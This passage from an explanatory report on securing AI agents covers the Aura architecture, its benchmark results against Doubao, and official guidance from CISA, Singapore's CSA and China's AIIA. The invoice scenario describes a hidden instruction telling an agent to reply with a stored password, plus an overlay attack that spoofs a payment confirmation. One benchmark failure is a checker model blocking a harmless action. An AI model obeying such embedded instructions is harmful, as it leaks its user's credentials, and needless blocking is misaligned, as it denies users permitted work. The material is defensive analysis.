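Aura combines structured interfaces with several other safeguards. A system agent interprets the user's request and plans the task but can't operate other companies' apps. Each app has its own agent, which runs in a sandbox and receives only the information it needs for its step. A protected component called the Agent Kernel passes messages between the agents. It checks each agent's cryptographic identity, which a counterfeit app would lack, and blocks connections to internet addresses that the agent hasn't registered. Before a sensitive action, a language model assesses whether the action fits the user's request and refers doubtful cases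 to the user.

Zou and colleagues compared Aura with two versions of Doubao on the 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench described earlier:

| Result | Doubao Standard | Doubao Pro | Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed, of 35 | 26 (74.3%) | 27 (77.1%) | 33 (94.3%) |
| Safety tasks failed, of 45 | 19 (42.2%) | 18 (40.0%) | 2 (4.4%) |
| Average time per ordinary task | 441 seconds | 513 seconds | 69 seconds |

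Aura did much better, but the comparison can't show why, because the model, the interface and the security checks all differed. Aura's designers ran the test, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash model on a simulated phone with mock app interfaces, while Doubao had to operate real screens. Testing the same model with and without each part of Aura would be more informative. The sample is also small, and two failures in 45 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15%.

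With Aura, "attack success" fell to 4.4%, but Doubao had already resisted all ten prompt injection tasks, so all of the gain came from the other 35 safety tasks. The fall is therefore not evidence that Aura prevents more prompt injections. In one of the 35 tasks, Aura's social media agent refused to endorse a hateful post. A better filter might have achieved the same with an agent that operates an ordinary screen.

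Aura's two failures on ordinary tasks show that a structured system can still fail because of a model's mistakes. In one, the system agent misread a success signal and repeated the same call until it ran out of time. In the other, the model that checks sensitive actions blocked a harmless one.

Phone makers would have to build the kernel and run a registry of agents, and app developers would have to supply the app agents. Companies that refused to let Doubao operate their apps might accept this arrangement more readily, because they would choose which functions to offer.

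### One invoice and all the safeguards

Anna, the furniture maker from the liability example, has installed every safeguard described above. She asks her agent to pay an €8,000 invoice emailed from the real address of the timber merchant Nordholz. But a criminal has broken into the merchant's mailbox and replaced the account number on the invoice. The criminal has also hidden an instruction in the file for agents to reply with the password for Anna's online store, which is in an old email.

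The agent runs on a separate computer that has access only to the workshop's mailbox and the bank's payment function. This keeps her family photos and personal mail safe, but the agent needs the mailbox and the bank for this task. Its permission covers bills up to €10,000 and its token expires after ten minutes, so an €8,000 payment that takes a few seconds is within both limits.

Provenance tracking stops the hidden instruction. Anna asked for a payment, so the plan contains no step for sending a reply, and the password stays in the mailbox. If she had asked the agent to "deal with this email", a reply would have been part of the task, and protecting the password would have depended on a rule about what replies may contain. Once the password was sent, an undo function could not have recalled it. Anna could have changed the password, but she could not have erased what the thief had already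 copied from the store.

The account number also comes from the email, so the system asks Anna to approve it. She compares the number in the confirmation with the one on the invoice. They match because the criminal wrote the invoice, so she approves the payment, and the structured interface passes the criminal's account number to the bank accurately.

If the agent had used the screen instead, the confirmation could have been false. A malicious app with permission to draw over other apps could have shown Anna the merchant's old number while the payment form contained the criminal's number. The bank could prevent this by showing the real payment details on a separate device, but that would not help if Anna believed a false number was correct.

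A one-day delay would give Anna time to cancel, but only if somebody noticed the fraud in that time. She may hear nothing until the merchant sends a reminder weeks later. By then, restoring every file on her computer from the snapshots would not recover the money.

Anna could probably have caught the fraud with the older precaution of phoning the merchant, on a number from earlier paperwork, before paying the changed account. Software can help by comparing each account with previous payments and refusing a new one until she has made the call. But this check would not stop the earlier error, in which the agent paid the haulier Nordholz Transport instead of the timber merchant, because the haulier's account already appeared in previous payments. Anna could have caught that error only by noticing the name in the confirmation.

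### What officials recommend

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate released joint guidance on AI agents, written with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since eliminating a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

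Singapore's CSA followed with its own advisory on 28 May. It wants the system itself to enforce human approval for payments, important deletions and messages to outsiders, because an instruction in the agent's prompt is not enough. It also recommends using several agents with narrow tasks instead of one with broad access. After a compromise, it advises organisations to rebuild the agent's environment from a known good version, since a restart may leave poisoned memory in place.

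China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) wrote its deployment guide with companies including Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. The guide is more permissive than the joint guidance, as one would expect from companies that want people to use agents. It allows high-risk actions such as transferring money if a person confirms them, and advises users to start with few permissions and add more as needed. It also divides the work between providers and users, and covers removing an agent, which many people neglect. It advises users to cancel all the agent's credentials, then try the old keys to confirm they no longer work.

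All three documents recommend least privilege, isolation, human approval for consequential actions, and logging. This agreement is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because the documents draw on the same established security principles. They support their advice with general reasoning and hypothetical scenarios, and don't measure how much each safeguard reduces harm.

The lack of a trial matters little for least privilege, because removing a permission has a predictable effect. The effect of human approval is harder to predict because it depends on what people do, and Anthropic's later experiment found that they often approve dangerous commands. The joint guidance also recommends other layers of protection, and CSA and AIIA concentrate approvals on high-risk actions, where people may pay more attention. None of these sources shows how often a tired employee would catch a false payment.

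The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is also hard to follow. After the gym incident, the Australian Signals Directorate repeated this advice for individuals and also advised them to review and approve what an agent does. But booking a gym class seems very low-risk. To recognise the risk, the user would have needed to know that the booking system let the agent change other customers' places.

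CSA's most useful recommendation may be to test the controls before relying on them. An organisation can ask its agent to do something forbidden, such as paying an unknown account, and see whether the system blocks the action. It could also add a fake payment to the real ones awaiting approval and count how many employees approve it.
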